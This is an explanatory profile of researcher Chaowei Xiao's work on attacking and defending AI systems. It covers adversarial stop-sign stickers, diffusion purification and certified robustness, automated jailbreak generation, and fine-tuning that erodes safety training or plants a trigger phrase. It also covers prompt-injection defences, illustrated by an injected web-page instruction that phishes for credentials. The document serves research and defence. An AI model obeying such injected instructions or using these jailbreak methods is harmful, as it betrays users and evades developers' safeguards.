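# Chaowei Xiao's public views on securing AI systems against attack

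## From altered stop signs to language models, 2018 to 2023

Chaowei Xiao is a computer scientist who attacks AI systems to learn how they fail and builds defences against such attacks. He is an assistant professor at Johns Hopkins University and a faculty researcher at the chip maker NVIDIA. His early work dealt with image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories. Around 2023 he turned to the models behind chatbots, and later to AI systems that browse, send email and run software for a user. In talks and project statements he has argued that attackers can undo a model's safety training, that testers need to automate the search for weaknesses in AI, and that a model needs protection around it as well as inside it.

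Xiao received his bachelor's degree from Tsinghua University in 2015 and his doctorate from the University of Michigan in 2020, according to NVIDIA's *Chaowei Xiao* page. He then worked at NVIDIA as a research scientist, and he kept that job when he became a professor at Arizona State University. Arizona State's *Chaowei Xiao* page lists him among the new faculty of 2021–2022. He later moved to UW–Madison, apparently in 2023, according to the university's *CDIS Welcomes New Faculty*. Xiao writes on his site that he spent two years there, so he probably joined Johns Hopkins in about 2025. His laboratory's biography, SaFoLab's *Chaowei Xiao*, listed him at Johns Hopkins by January 2026.

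Xiao's public statements are mostly in short forms such as talk abstracts, slides, tutorials and a personal web page. The news list of SaFoLab (Safe and Secure Foundation Model Systems Lab) includes a 2023 tutorial on the trustworthiness of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products build on, and talks at three conferences in 2024 on the security of language models. Funders and universities have also described his work. For example, Schmidt Sciences' *Fellows Community* page summarises the project behind his 2024 fellowship. Xiao's web page is in his own words, so it is stronger evidence of his views than a funder's summary, which may not be, or a paper whose claims he shares with eight other authors.

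A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text that answers or acts on written instructions. Safety alignment is training meant to make a model refuse harmful requests and follow its developer's rules, while fine-tuning is any further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-aligned model to produce what it was trained to refuse. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page, to divert it from the user's task. This is a particular worry with agents, which are language models that act through tools, for example by reading files, browsing or sending email. Every tool adds to the attack surface, which is all the points where an attacker can influence the system. One remedy is information flow control, which uses rules enforced outside the model to restrict which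 data may reach which step or tool.

Red teaming means attacking one's own system, by hand or automatically, to find weaknesses before others do. The attack success rate is the share of test attempts that get the model to do what the attacker wants. An adaptive attack is designed to beat a known defence, which makes it a much harder test than an attack that ignores the defence.

### The stop sign

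An adversarial example is an input altered so that a person still reads it correctly but a model gets it wrong. Many early examples were purely digital, with pixel changes too faint to notice. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) tried to make such an attack work on a real road sign, where the camera moves, the light changes and the attacker can't control the background. Xiao was the sixth of nine authors on the paper, which appeared in 2018 at CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference.

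Finding an adversarial example is a search for the worst input. Take a picture x, a classifier f and the wrong answer y* that the attacker wants. The attacker looks for the smallest change δ for which f(x + δ) = y*. "Smallest" is a stand-in for "a person would still read it correctly", and on a street the stand-in breaks down, because a change too faint for a person to see may also be too faint for a camera to pick up. So the team allowed visible changes and made them look like graffiti, which people tend to ignore. Their search minimised this sum:

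λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + average over i of J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y*)

M is a mask that confines the change to the places where stickers will go, and λ sets how much the size of the change counts. NPS is a penalty for colours that a printer can't reproduce. J measures how far the classifier's answer is from y*. The average runs over many images xᵢ of the sign, including real photographs taken at various distances and angles and images with artificial changes in cropping or brightness. Tᵢ warps the stickers to fit each view. The averaging matters most, because it makes the search look for a single set of stickers that works across these views. To decide where the stickers should go, the team first ran the search over the whole sign with a penalty that favours few changes, then placed the mask where the changes were concentrated.

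They built two classifiers to attack. They trained one on 17 kinds of American sign, and it scored 91% on its ordinary test set. They trained the other on German signs, with American stop signs swapped in, and it scored 95.7%. Indoors, they put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and photographed it from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees off centre. The first classifier labelled the sign "Speed Limit 45" in all 15 photographs, and the second labelled it "Speed Limit 80" in 80% of them. For the road test, they fixed a smartphone camera to a car, started recording about 250 feet from the sign, drove towards it at up to 20 mph and checked every tenth frame. The first classifier gave the wrong label the attackers had chosen in 84.8% of those frames, and the second did so in 87.5%. They counted an image as a success only if the classifier also identified the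 clean sign correctly from the same position, so the errors came from the stickers rather than a bad viewing angle.

The detailed results are less even than the headline result. At 5 feet and 45 degrees, the first classifier gave "Speed Limit 45" a confidence of 0.37 and "Stop" 0.31, so the attack succeeded only narrowly. Another set of stickers, spelling LOVE and HATE, had a success rate of only 66.67%, and four of its five failures came at the closest distance.

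There are bigger reasons for caution. The attackers had full access to the classifier and cropped every image by hand so that the sign filled the frame. When they cropped more or less at random, the rate at which the classifiers reported the wrong sign the attackers had chosen fell to 70% and 60%, although they still failed to recognise a stop sign in 90% and 100% of cases. A classifier also only labels a sign that something else has already located. Cars more often use object detectors, which must find the sign as well. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a 2019 review, cited several works in which signs of this kind posed no current danger to detectors. Eykholt and most of the same team reported in a follow-up note, which Xiao did not co-author, that an improved version fooled a detector.

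So the experiment fooled no actual car. Somesh Jha, a security researcher at Wisconsin–Madison who later wrote papers with Xiao, called such attacks "largely theoretical" in an interview with Barncard (2020), in *Teaching machine learning to check senses may avoid sophisticated attacks*. He suggested checking one sensor against another. For example, a laser scanner can detect that a supposed speed-limit sign is an octagon, and GPS can show that the car is at a junction. Researchers still use the sticker attack as a test. *Redesigning Traffic Signs to Mitigate Machine-Learning Patch Attacks* (2024), which tries to protect drivers by changing the signs, found that a variant of it was stronger than every other attack in the comparison.

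The stop-sign experiment may have affected public opinion more than it affected cars. Bo Li, a co-author, told the South China Morning Post that it had made people realise how much security matters for AI. The Science Museum in London displayed one of the signs. Xiao (2020) gave a similar reason for his attack research in the abstract for his doctoral defence, *Machine Learning in Adversarial Environments*. He granted that we seem ready for deep learning (DL) but asked, "is DL ready for us?" He wrote that he would show real-world attacks to raise awareness and motivate work on defence, and would end the talk with a method for reducing the threat.

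### Cleaning the picture first

The standard defence at the time was adversarial training, in which developers generate attacked images and train the classifier on them. It works fairly well against the kind of attack used in training and often poorly against others. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022), on which Xiao was fourth of six authors, introduced a method called DiffPure. It leaves the classifier unchanged and cleans each image before the classifier receives it.

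It relies on a diffusion model, the kind of image generator that learns to turn random noise into a picture by removing a little noise at a time. DiffPure takes the attacked image x_a and blends in noise ε:

x(t*) = √α · x_a + √(1 − α) · ε

Here t* runs from 0 (no noise) to 1 (almost pure noise), and α shrinks as t* grows. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step, and the classifier receives the result. The noise is meant to destroy the attacker's delicate pattern while leaving enough of the image for the model to restore the stop sign or the cat.

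Choosing how much noise to add involves a tradeoff. Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise makes clean and attacked images statistically harder to tell apart, which favors adding more. They also proved a limit on how far the cleaned image can drift from the original, but that limit loosens as the noise level, t*, rises. With too much noise, the diffusion model produces a clear image of something else. In one demonstration they used t* = 0.3.

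Nie and colleagues reported accuracy under attack up to 5.44 percentage points higher than adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, and up to 7.68 points higher on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Against types of attack that the rival methods had not trained for, the gain reached 36 points. They also tested with adaptive attacks, which is difficult because the attacker must trace the effect of each pixel back through every cleaning step, and memory use grows with the number of steps. They used a mathematical shortcut, the adjoint method, to keep memory use constant.

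A year later, *DiffAttack* (2023) got through the defence. According to the paper, earlier automated attacks had failed because their calculations became unstable, they needed too much memory, and the randomness in the cleaning disrupted them. They had failed at least partly because they were hard to run, which is weak evidence that no attack exists. Surviving tests shows only that a defence resists the attacks tried on it. Researchers are still working on this kind of defence, and *NADD* (2026) is a recent attempt to improve it.

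### What a provable guarantee proves

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, had already called this problem a "cat-and-mouse game" and offered provable guarantees as a way to end it. A provable guarantee is a mathematical proof that no attack within a stated limit, including one nobody has invented yet, can change a system's output.

Randomized smoothing gets such a proof by voting. Make many copies of the image, add fresh random noise to each, classify them all and return the most common answer. Now suppose an attacker alters the original slightly. The cloud of noisy copies shifts, but it still overlaps heavily with the old cloud, so the winning answer can't lose all its votes at once. Cohen and colleagues worked out the worst classifier that could be hiding behind a given vote count, and from that the distance within which the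 winner cannot change:

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

R is the radius of the guarantee, and σ is the strength of the noise. p_A is the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning answer, and p_B is the same for the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0.

If σ = 0.5 and the winner gets 90% of the noisy copies and the runner-up 10%, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. Multiplying the difference, 2.56, by 0.25 gives R ≈ 0.64. With a 99% to 1% split, the radius would be about 1.16. More noise also widens the radius for a given vote, but it makes the pictures harder to classify, which shrinks the winner's lead. Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates it from samples, and the guarantee holds with very high probability rather than certainty.

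Xiao's contribution was a better way to use the diffusion model in this scheme. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *DensePure*, a paper for the 2023 ICLR conference, that DiffPure had no provable guarantee. Xiao was one of the paper's four equal first authors. Earlier in 2022, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues had combined diffusion cleaning with randomized smoothing, cleaning each noisy copy once, in a single step. DensePure cleans each noisy copy 40 times with different random seeds, classifies all 40 results and takes a majority vote.

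Repeating the cleaning helps because its result is random. Xiao and colleagues showed that, for an ideal diffusion model, the chance of getting back a particular clean image x is proportional to p(x) · exp(−‖x − x_a‖²/2σ_t²), where p(x) is how common such an image is in the data, x_a is the attacked image and σ_t is the strength of the noise. The restored image therefore tends to be both realistic and close to the attacked one. A single attempt may still produce an image of the wrong object, but a vote over 40 attempts makes such an error less likely to change the result. This analysis explains why the cleaning works, but the certificate still comes from the smoothing formula.

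The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet, which is the share of test images for which the answer is correct and provably stays the same under any change to the image within the given radius.

| Radius | Cohen and colleagues | Carlini and colleagues | Xiao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 74.0% | 77.8% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 59.8% | 67.0% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 31.0% | 42.2% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 19.0% | 25.8% |

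The last two columns are the fair comparison, because both methods used the same diffusion model and classifier. Part of the improvement over the 2019 figures probably comes from that newer classifier, which was trained on a larger dataset. The method does improve on Carlini and colleagues' results, but it takes much more computation. It cleans each noisy copy 40 times at ten steps each, or 400 steps in total, and smoothing needs many noisy copies per image. Xiao and colleagues list this computation as the method's main limitation. Accuracy on unattacked images also drops, from 88.6% for the plain classifier to 67.8% at the noise level they used for the two largest radii.

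The radii are also small. Cohen and colleagues calculate that a radius of 1.0 allows an attacker to change one pixel by the full 255 brightness levels, 100 pixels by 25 levels each, or 1,000 pixels by 8. The radius of 0.64 from the worked example allows about 16 levels across 100 pixels. A sticker that changes 1,000 pixels by 100 levels each has a size of about 12.4 on the same scale, nearly twenty times that radius, so the certificate doesn't cover it. The stickers on the 2018 stop sign were bold black and white shapes, the sort of change that falls outside the radius. Tilting the sign or moving the camera can also change many pixels at once. Even inside the radius, the proof shows only that the answer won't change, and that answer may be wrong.

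The problem is worse with text, because rewording a request replaces whole words while keeping the meaning, and a radius measured in pixels doesn't apply to that. The habit of looking for the worst input instead of the typical one did carry over to language models, though. By October 2023 SaFoLab had announced a paper on inserting advertisements into the examples used to fine-tune language models, along with a tutorial on the models' security and privacy. Zimmerman (2026) reported in *FIU researchers reveal how altered images can bypass AI safeguards* that images can still be used to attack small models that take both images and text. Xiao still describes his aim as "both practical robustness and provable guarantee", and he now applies it to agents as well.

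## Why Xiao holds that safety training fails and testing must be automated, 2023 to 2024

Xiao set out his case on language models in June 2024, at a tutorial on their security and privacy at NAACL, a language technology conference (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2024). In his slides on attacks against models already in use, *Test-time Threats to LLMs* (2024), he argued that people can't write enough attacks by hand to test a model properly, and that testers need programs that find new kinds of attack on their own. He also warned that fine-tuning can weaken safety alignment. He didn't argue that safety training is useless, and some of the defences in the same talk are forms of training.

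### From hand-written attacks to automatic ones

Xiao objects in slides that the jailbreaks people write and share online are "hard to scale up for in-depth red-teaming". A developer who tests a model only against a few dozen known jailbreaks learns little about how it will respond to ones nobody has written yet. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) had already made the same complaint in almost the same words in their slides for *AutoDAN*, a paper on which Xiao was the last of four authors.

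Xiao then compared jailbreaks with adversarial examples. Both come from a search for the worst input, but text makes the search harder. An attacker trying to fool a classifier can aim at one particular wrong label, whereas a harmful answer can take countless forms. A program also cannot change a word very slightly, as it can a pixel.

Andy Zou and colleagues had already automated the search in 2023, but their attacks contained long runs of garbled characters. Xiao objected that a filter can catch these by their high perplexity, meaning that a language model assigns them a low probability. His slides cite a test by Neel Jain and colleagues and report that filtering cut the attack success rate to zero. Xiao added that real people were unlikely to type such text. A developer who installed the filter and reran the garbled attacks could see no failures and still have a model that is vulnerable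 to readable requests.

So testers needed attacks that were both automatic and readable, and AutoDAN was the group's first attempt. Xiao was not satisfied with it. The next slide reads, "The search space is still not big enough!!!" Other researchers kept finding quite different kinds of jailbreak by hand, while AutoDAN stayed close to attacks people had already written. Xiao asked whether a program could discover the kinds of attack as well as the wording. His answer was AutoDAN-Turbo, a then-unpublished system described in the slides as working "without human intervention or predefined scopes". In *AutoDAN-Turbo*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) gave the same reason for building it, that strategies designed by hand limit what red teaming can find.

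He similarly complained that existing prompt injection attacks were handcrafted and that researchers gave them goals too harmless to show the real danger. His group's automatic version needed only five training examples, equal to 0.3% of the test data, to beat the earlier methods it was compared with. In a later slide, Xiao also recommended supplementing readable attacks with unreadable ones from AmpleGCG, a program by Liao and colleagues that generates 200 of them in about four seconds.

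Xiao took the same position that October in a keynote in Salt Lake City. In the abstract, on ACM's page for the *Workshop on Large AI Systems and Models with Privacy and Safety Analysis* (2024), he promised to explain the principles of red teaming by "automatically generating jailbreak and prompt injection threats". Schmidt Sciences describes his 2024 fellowship project as building tools to "automatically discover and assess vulnerabilities in AI systems" and studying the harm AI can cause.

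### What the success rates support

Xiao's slides compare AutoDAN-Turbo with three earlier automated methods on seven models. The table gives the attack success rate for the best of the three, for AutoDAN-Turbo alone, and for AutoDAN-Turbo after the researchers added attack strategies devised by people. The sizes in brackets are in billions of parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

| Model | Best earlier method shown | AutoDAN-Turbo | With human strategies added |
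|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B) | 18.6% | 29.5% | 36.4% |
| Llama 2 (13B) | 16.6% | 33.7% | 38.6% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 22.1% | 34.5% | 41.4% |
| Gemma (7B) | 31.3% | 42.9% | 65.7% |
| Gemini Pro | 47.0% | 60.2% | 69.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 38.3% | 83.4% | 93.6% |
| Claude 2 | 4.1% | 12.4% | 13.5% |

These numbers are good evidence that better automated testing is needed. On GPT-4 Turbo, the older tools found fewer than half as many failures as the new one, so a developer who relied on them would have badly overestimated the model's safety. The numbers are weaker evidence that testing can do without people, because human strategies raised the success rate on every model, and by almost 23 points on Gemma.

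The table also doesn't show that safety training fails to the same degree in every model. AutoDAN-Turbo failed on almost nine in ten requests to Claude 2, perhaps because Anthropic had trained the model better or because the method was poorly suited to attacking it. AutoDAN-Turbo had access only to the text going in and out, so a filter around the model could also have blocked some of the attacks.

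The preprint *AutoDAN-Turbo* (2024) gives different figures for both of these models. It reports success rates on GPT-4 Turbo of 83.8% or 88.5%, depending on which language model ran the attack. The best rival method reached 51.7% in one comparison and 58.5% in another, so the lead is between 25 and 37 points rather than 45. On Claude 2 the new method succeeded only 3.0% of the time, compared with 4.8% for an earlier method. The paper also reports both 73.8% and 83.8% for what looks like the same set-up. The broad result on GPT-4 Turbo holds despite these discrepancies, but I wouldn't rely on the exact figures.

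The researchers counted an attack as a success when a separate AI model judged the answer both harmful and relevant. The tester could try up to 150 times on each of 400 harmful requests, so 83.8% is the share of requests on which it eventually succeeded, and the chance that any single message would work is lower. The tester had also practised on the same 400 requests, but the rival methods got as many tries in total, and its success rate fell by less than 4% on requests it had not practised on. On a second measure, which scores the quality of the harmful answers from 0 to 1, it averaged 0.25 across eight models, against 0.13 for the best rival. Some of the successes were probably of little practical use to a criminal.

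Another experiment in the paper supports Xiao's argument more strongly than the headline rate does. The tester built a library of 21 strategies by attacking the smallest Llama 2 model. The library scored 27.5% on that model and, with no further learning, scored higher on each of six others, including 48.0% on Gemini Pro. The weaknesses were therefore not specific to one model. None of the six was a version of Claude.

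Later work helps explain the gap between GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, presented results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models. General capability explained only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to jailbreaks, and Davies attributed the improvements to investment in safeguards. Resistance also varied by subject, which a single success rate does not show. Breaking a model's safeguards took five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content.

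### Weakening a model by training it further

Unlike jailbreaks, fine-tuning changes the model itself. Xiao warns in his slides that safety alignment can be "significantly compromised" by fine-tuning on harmful or even harmless examples, and he calls this a "very severe consequence" for companies that let customers fine-tune their models. His main evidence is *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), which he cited but did not co-author.

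Fine-tuning looks for a change Δθ to the model's weights θ that makes this sum as small as possible:

−Σ log p(aᵢ | xᵢ; θ + Δθ)

Here xᵢ stands for the instructions and message in example i, aᵢ is the answer the customer wants, and p is the probability that the altered model gives that answer. The sum shrinks as the wanted answers become more likely. It does not reward the model for continuing to refuse harmful requests, so even a well-meaning customer can erode its refusals without noticing.

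Qi and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo 330 harmful requests, had GPT-4 score the answers, and measured the share that got the worst possible score. That share rose from 1.8% for the original model to 91.8% after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, was enough to make the model answer nearly any harmful request. Ten examples with no openly toxic content raised the share to 87.3%, and none of the moderation tools the team tried flagged the examples.

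Harmless training data did less damage, but after one pass through Alpaca, a popular collection of ordinary instructions, the model still gave the worst kind of answer to 31.8% of the requests. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget its earlier safety training, or that training it to be helpful may conflict with training it to refuse. Mixing in safe examples cut the share from 91.8% to 23.0% with openly harmful data and from 31.8% to 19.7% at best with Alpaca. Xiao's slide labels this remedy "Not Effective", which is harsher than those figures warrant, though the remedy never restored the original level of safety.

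The team trained a model to misbehave only when a request contained a secret phrase. It misbehaved on 4.2% of the ordinary test requests and on 63.3% of those with the phrase, so a standard test would probably have missed the problem. All these attacks require the ability to fine-tune the model, which someone who only chats with it doesn't have.

### Safeguards in 2026

These success rates are for GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2, which are long out of date. Some of their successors are much harder to break. OpenAI reports in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of cyberattack jailbreaks, up from 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI chose the tests, and they cover only one kind of harm, so the figures aren't comparable with Xiao's table. In a September 2026 system card (a developer's safety report on its models), Anthropic said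 it had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Claude Fable 5.1. It also said that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to plain harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, compares four leading models from different companies under the same conditions. It estimates what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or cyberattacks. An automated toolkit sent the models several hundred thousand prompts. It found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI put the likely cost of finding one at more than $14,000. Breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300, and $58 was enough to break Grok 4.5 in every field tested. The wide spread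 in Xiao's 2024 table has persisted among much stronger models. Human expertise also still matters, since it multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold for some models.

GPT-5.6 Sol looks weak in OpenAI's tests and strong in FAR.AI's, probably because OpenAI's 59% measures the model's own refusals, while FAR.AI attacked the model with its outer filters in place. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows how much results can differ with and without such filters. An early version of Astra rarely refused requests on one biology test when its outer biology filters were switched off, while versions with all their safeguards refused every time. SecureBio caught this gap in the model's training before release and reported it, and OpenAI supplied an update that refused every request even without the filters.

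Stronger safeguards have not ended jailbreaks. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that one model took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as another released six months earlier, but the institute still found weaknesses in every system it tested. In mid-2026, a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 led the US government to impose export controls on it. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a new filter blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. So Xiao's claim that attackers can get past safety training still holds, but doing so now takes much more effort for the best-defended models.

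Developers have adopted the kind of testing he called for. OpenAI used automated red teaming to find universal jailbreaks while strengthening GPT-5.6, and its *Safety overview* (2026) describes new rounds of this testing for GPT-6 Astra.

### How many attacks are enough?

Bo Li, who worked with Xiao on both the stop-sign attack and AutoDAN-Turbo, has found a limit to what more automation can add. In the talk *Guarding the Age of Agents*, Li (2025) described a platform for testing agents with about 15 automated red-teaming methods. When the team added more, the attack success rate "didn't dramatically improve". Li attributed this to the existing methods already being varied enough to cover most kinds of attack. Li gave no success rates and said the team was still working out what full coverage would mean.

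This is in some tension with Xiao's complaint that the search space was too small, and with the aim of discovering as many strategies as possible. It doesn't conflict with his case for automation, since Li's methods are all automated. There were already signs of the same limit in AutoDAN-Turbo's results. When the researchers let other models extend the library of 21 strategies to between 23 and 35, success rates rose by less than five points in every case.

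However, the success rate would also level off if all 15 methods missed the same weakness. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced a new automated technique that produced universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so at least one new method was still worth adding. Li's result is a good reason to stop adding similar attacks, but a much weaker reason to believe that a model has no weaknesses left.

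## How Xiao weighs attack research against defence, 2024 to 2025

Red teaming shows developers that a model can fail, but not where to fix it. In his June 2024 slides, Xiao sorts defences against prompt injection into three levels: training the model to resist attacks, changing what happens when it answers, and controlling the system around it. His group had developed a defence at each level, although its training method, BackdoorAlign, addresses harmful fine-tuning rather than prompt injection and comes from the jailbreak half of the talk.

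Xiao lists three drawbacks of the first level: "huge training cost", "predefined attacks" and compromised "clean performance", meaning that the model gets worse at ordinary work. In this kind of training, developers fine-tune the model on examples of injected instructions, each paired with a safe answer. Xiao accepts in his slides that this makes a model more robust. But the model learns from the attacks in the examples, and a new attack may look nothing like them. On cost, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *FATH*, a paper on which Xiao was the last author, that many developers build on a model they can't retrain, and that the others must pay to retrain theirs whenever an unforeseen attack gets through. The slides give no figures for the three drawbacks, so they give reasons to add other defences but don't show how badly training performs.

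### BackdoorAlign: a secret prompt that triggers refusals

Qi and colleagues had shown that fine-tuning can plant a secret phrase that makes a model misbehave. In *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) used the same technique to plant a phrase that makes a model respond safely. Xiao was the last of the paper's ten authors, who also included Qi. In his slides, Xiao calls the method "Making Backdoor for Good!!"

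The method is for companies that let customers upload training examples but do the fine-tuning and run the model themselves. The company adds a few safety examples, each a harmful question with a refusal as the answer. In front of each one it puts a secret prompt of 150 random tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads. Fine-tuning then minimises two sums instead of one:

−Σ log p(aᵢ | xᵢ) − Σ log p(aⱼ | s, xⱼ)

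The first sum is the ordinary fine-tuning sum over the customer's examples, and the second covers the company's examples. The secret prompt, s, appears only in the second sum, so the model learns to connect it with refusing. Harmful examples from the customer may strengthen the connection, because they teach the model how to respond when s is missing. The company then puts s in front of every request, harmful or not.

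The team fine-tuned two models on 100 harmful examples and added 11 safety examples, each for a different kind of harm. GPT-4 scored the models' answers from 1 (safe) to 5 (fully harmful).

| Version of the model | Llama 2 (7B) | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 1.11 | 1.25 |
| Attacked, no defence | 4.68 | 4.86 |
| Attacked, 11 safety examples without the secret prompt | 2.49 | 4.55 |
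| Attacked, BackdoorAlign | 1.22 | 1.73 |

The same 11 examples did almost nothing for GPT-3.5 Turbo without the secret prompt. Adding it cut the attack success rate from 60% to 14.9%, still well above the original model's 5.5%. On Llama 2, the rate was 3.6% with the secret prompt and 26.2% when the team removed it after training. These rates are rough because the team counted every answer without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack, and its list of refusal phrases included "Hello!". GPT-4's scores are probably a better guide.

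BackdoorAlign does fairly well against two of Xiao's own objections to training. Its eleven examples add little expense, and it hardly affected ordinary performance. The attack alone cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on a set of science questions from 82.5% to 69.8%, and accuracy with BackdoorAlign was 69.2%. When the team hid the 100 harmful examples among 1,000 ordinary ones about summarising conversations, BackdoorAlign cut the attack success rate on Llama 2 from 72% to 10.6%, with only a slight loss in summary quality.

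The objection about known attacks is harder to dismiss, because the main experiments include no adaptive attack in which a customer tries to extract or override the secret prompt. The team assumed that customers would never learn this prompt, and built it from random tokens because a customer might guess a meaningful sentence and train the model to disregard it. The defence also held against another fine-tuning attack, which gives the model a new identity as an "Absolutely Obedient Agent", but that attack wasn't designed to beat BackdoorAlign. The method can't protect a model that people download, since they can leave the prompt out.

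### FATH: sorting answers instead of refusing

At the second level, the developer leaves the model unchanged but changes how it handles each request. Xiao's example is a user who asks for today's weather in New York. The model reads a web page that gives the weather as 74 °F and partly sunny. An attacker has added an instruction to the page that tells the model to make the user enter their credentials at a link to claim a $100 Amazon gift card.

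Xiao first shows how two simpler defences fail. In the first, the developer puts the user's request and the web page under separate headings and tells the model to obey only the request. But the attacker can write a fake answer and a fake new request into the page, so that the model treats the gift-card instruction as the user's. The second defence puts secret tags around each part, which would stop the attacker from forging the boundary. The model may still obey the injected instruction, because it has learned to follow instructions wherever they appear.

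FATH has the model respond to every instruction it finds, including injected ones, and then filters the output. For each query, a program generates five new tags with a keyed hash, a function whose output nobody can predict without the key. Two tags mark the user's request and the outside text. The other three mark the model's reasoning, its authorised answer and any unauthorised answers. The model should put the weather in the authorised answer and the gift-card message in an unauthorised one. A rule-based program then releases only the text inside the authorised tag, so the user reads that New York is partly sunny but doesn't see the gift-card offer.

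The program checks the tag but not the content, so an attack succeeds if it gets the model to put the gift-card message in the authorised part. Wang, Wu and colleagues tested this with an adaptive attack that invented tags and told the model to put the injected answer in the authorised part. The attack never worked on GPT-3.5, but it worked 26% to 34% of the time on Llama 3 (8B), depending on the injected task. A much simpler defence, which repeats the user's request after the outside text, let through 33% to 39% of the attacks aimed at it, so FATH's advantage on that model was small.

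The method also lowered the average quality of ordinary answers on Llama 3 from 8.31 to 6.73 out of 10, while the simpler defence scored 8.19. The paper calls this a small decrease, which seems to understate it.

FATH did better on InjecAgent, a benchmark that uses injected text to try to make an agent misuse its tools. The adaptive attack failed there on both models. An attack with full access to Llama 3's weights also failed, although the team tried it with only one injected instruction, to print the word "Hacked". The team wrote its own adaptive attacks by hand, so a determined outsider might do better. FATH assumes that the attacker can't see the tags or change the user's request, and that the model can follow fairly complicated instructions. Developers also need to write a new prompt for each application.

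### Keeping the planner away from untrusted text

The first two levels both depend on the model behaving correctly. In *System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, Wu, Cecchetti and Xiao (2024) assume that any untrusted text can take over a model that reads it. They split the agent into a language model that plans the steps and a rule-based program that carries them out. A security monitor between the two applies information flow control so that the planner never reads anything from an untrusted source.

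Xiao's slides use the request "Read the file A and send it to Alice". The planner writes each step as a form with fixed fields:

| Field | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Read the file A | Send the file A to Alice |
| Tool | Read file | Send email |
| Input | The name "A" | A reference to the output of step 1, and Alice's address |

The monitor checks that the first form is valid, and the program opens the file. The monitor stores the contents in temporary memory and gives the planner a reference to them. Before the planner writes the second form, the monitor checks whether file A is trusted. If it isn't, the planner gets only the reference, and the program inserts the contents when it sends the email. If file A contains an instruction to send everything to an attacker called Mallory, Alice will receive that sentence as part of the file, but Mallory gets nothing because the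 planner never reads it.

The monitor labels every piece of data, and when a step combines several pieces, the result is only as trustworthy as the least trustworthy piece. In one of the paper's tests, a user asks the agent to read emails about budgets and notify a manager if any budget exceeds $1,000. The monitor shows the planner two emails from colleagues, with budgets of $724 and $1,024, and withholds a third in which an attacker asks for all the budgets. The agent can therefore still act on information from people the user trusts.

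Wu and colleagues prove a guarantee for this design. Let q be the user's request and π a plan, and let Q₁ and Q₂ be two versions of all the information the system can reach, with identical trusted parts. Then:

Pr[π | q, Q₁] = Pr[π | q, Q₂]

Even if an attacker rewrites every untrusted file and web page, the likelihood of each plan doesn't change. Unlike the guarantees for images, this guarantee holds regardless of the size of the change, but it requires correct labels and trustworthy tools. If an attacker takes over a colleague's email account, the monitor will treat the attacker's messages as trusted, and the proof doesn't protect against them.

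On the InjecAgent benchmark, 28.7% of the basic attacks and 44.5% of the strengthened ones succeeded against an ordinary agent running on GPT-4 Turbo. The new system reduced the success rate to 0% on all four models Wu and colleagues tried. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the team labelled every tool output as untrusted, so none of the attacks reached the planner. The benchmark's attacks were also fixed, so it didn't test adaptive attacks. The proof covers any wording an attacker might put in untrusted text, but not attacks on the labels or the tools.

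The defence protects the plan but not the content. For example, an attacker can still put an instruction in a web page telling the model that summarises it to refuse. The authors treat such attacks as outside the paper's scope. In separate tests of usefulness, GPT-4 Turbo did at least as well with the defence as in an ordinary agent, but GPT-3.5 Turbo's success rate on tasks with several tools fell from 80% to 60%.

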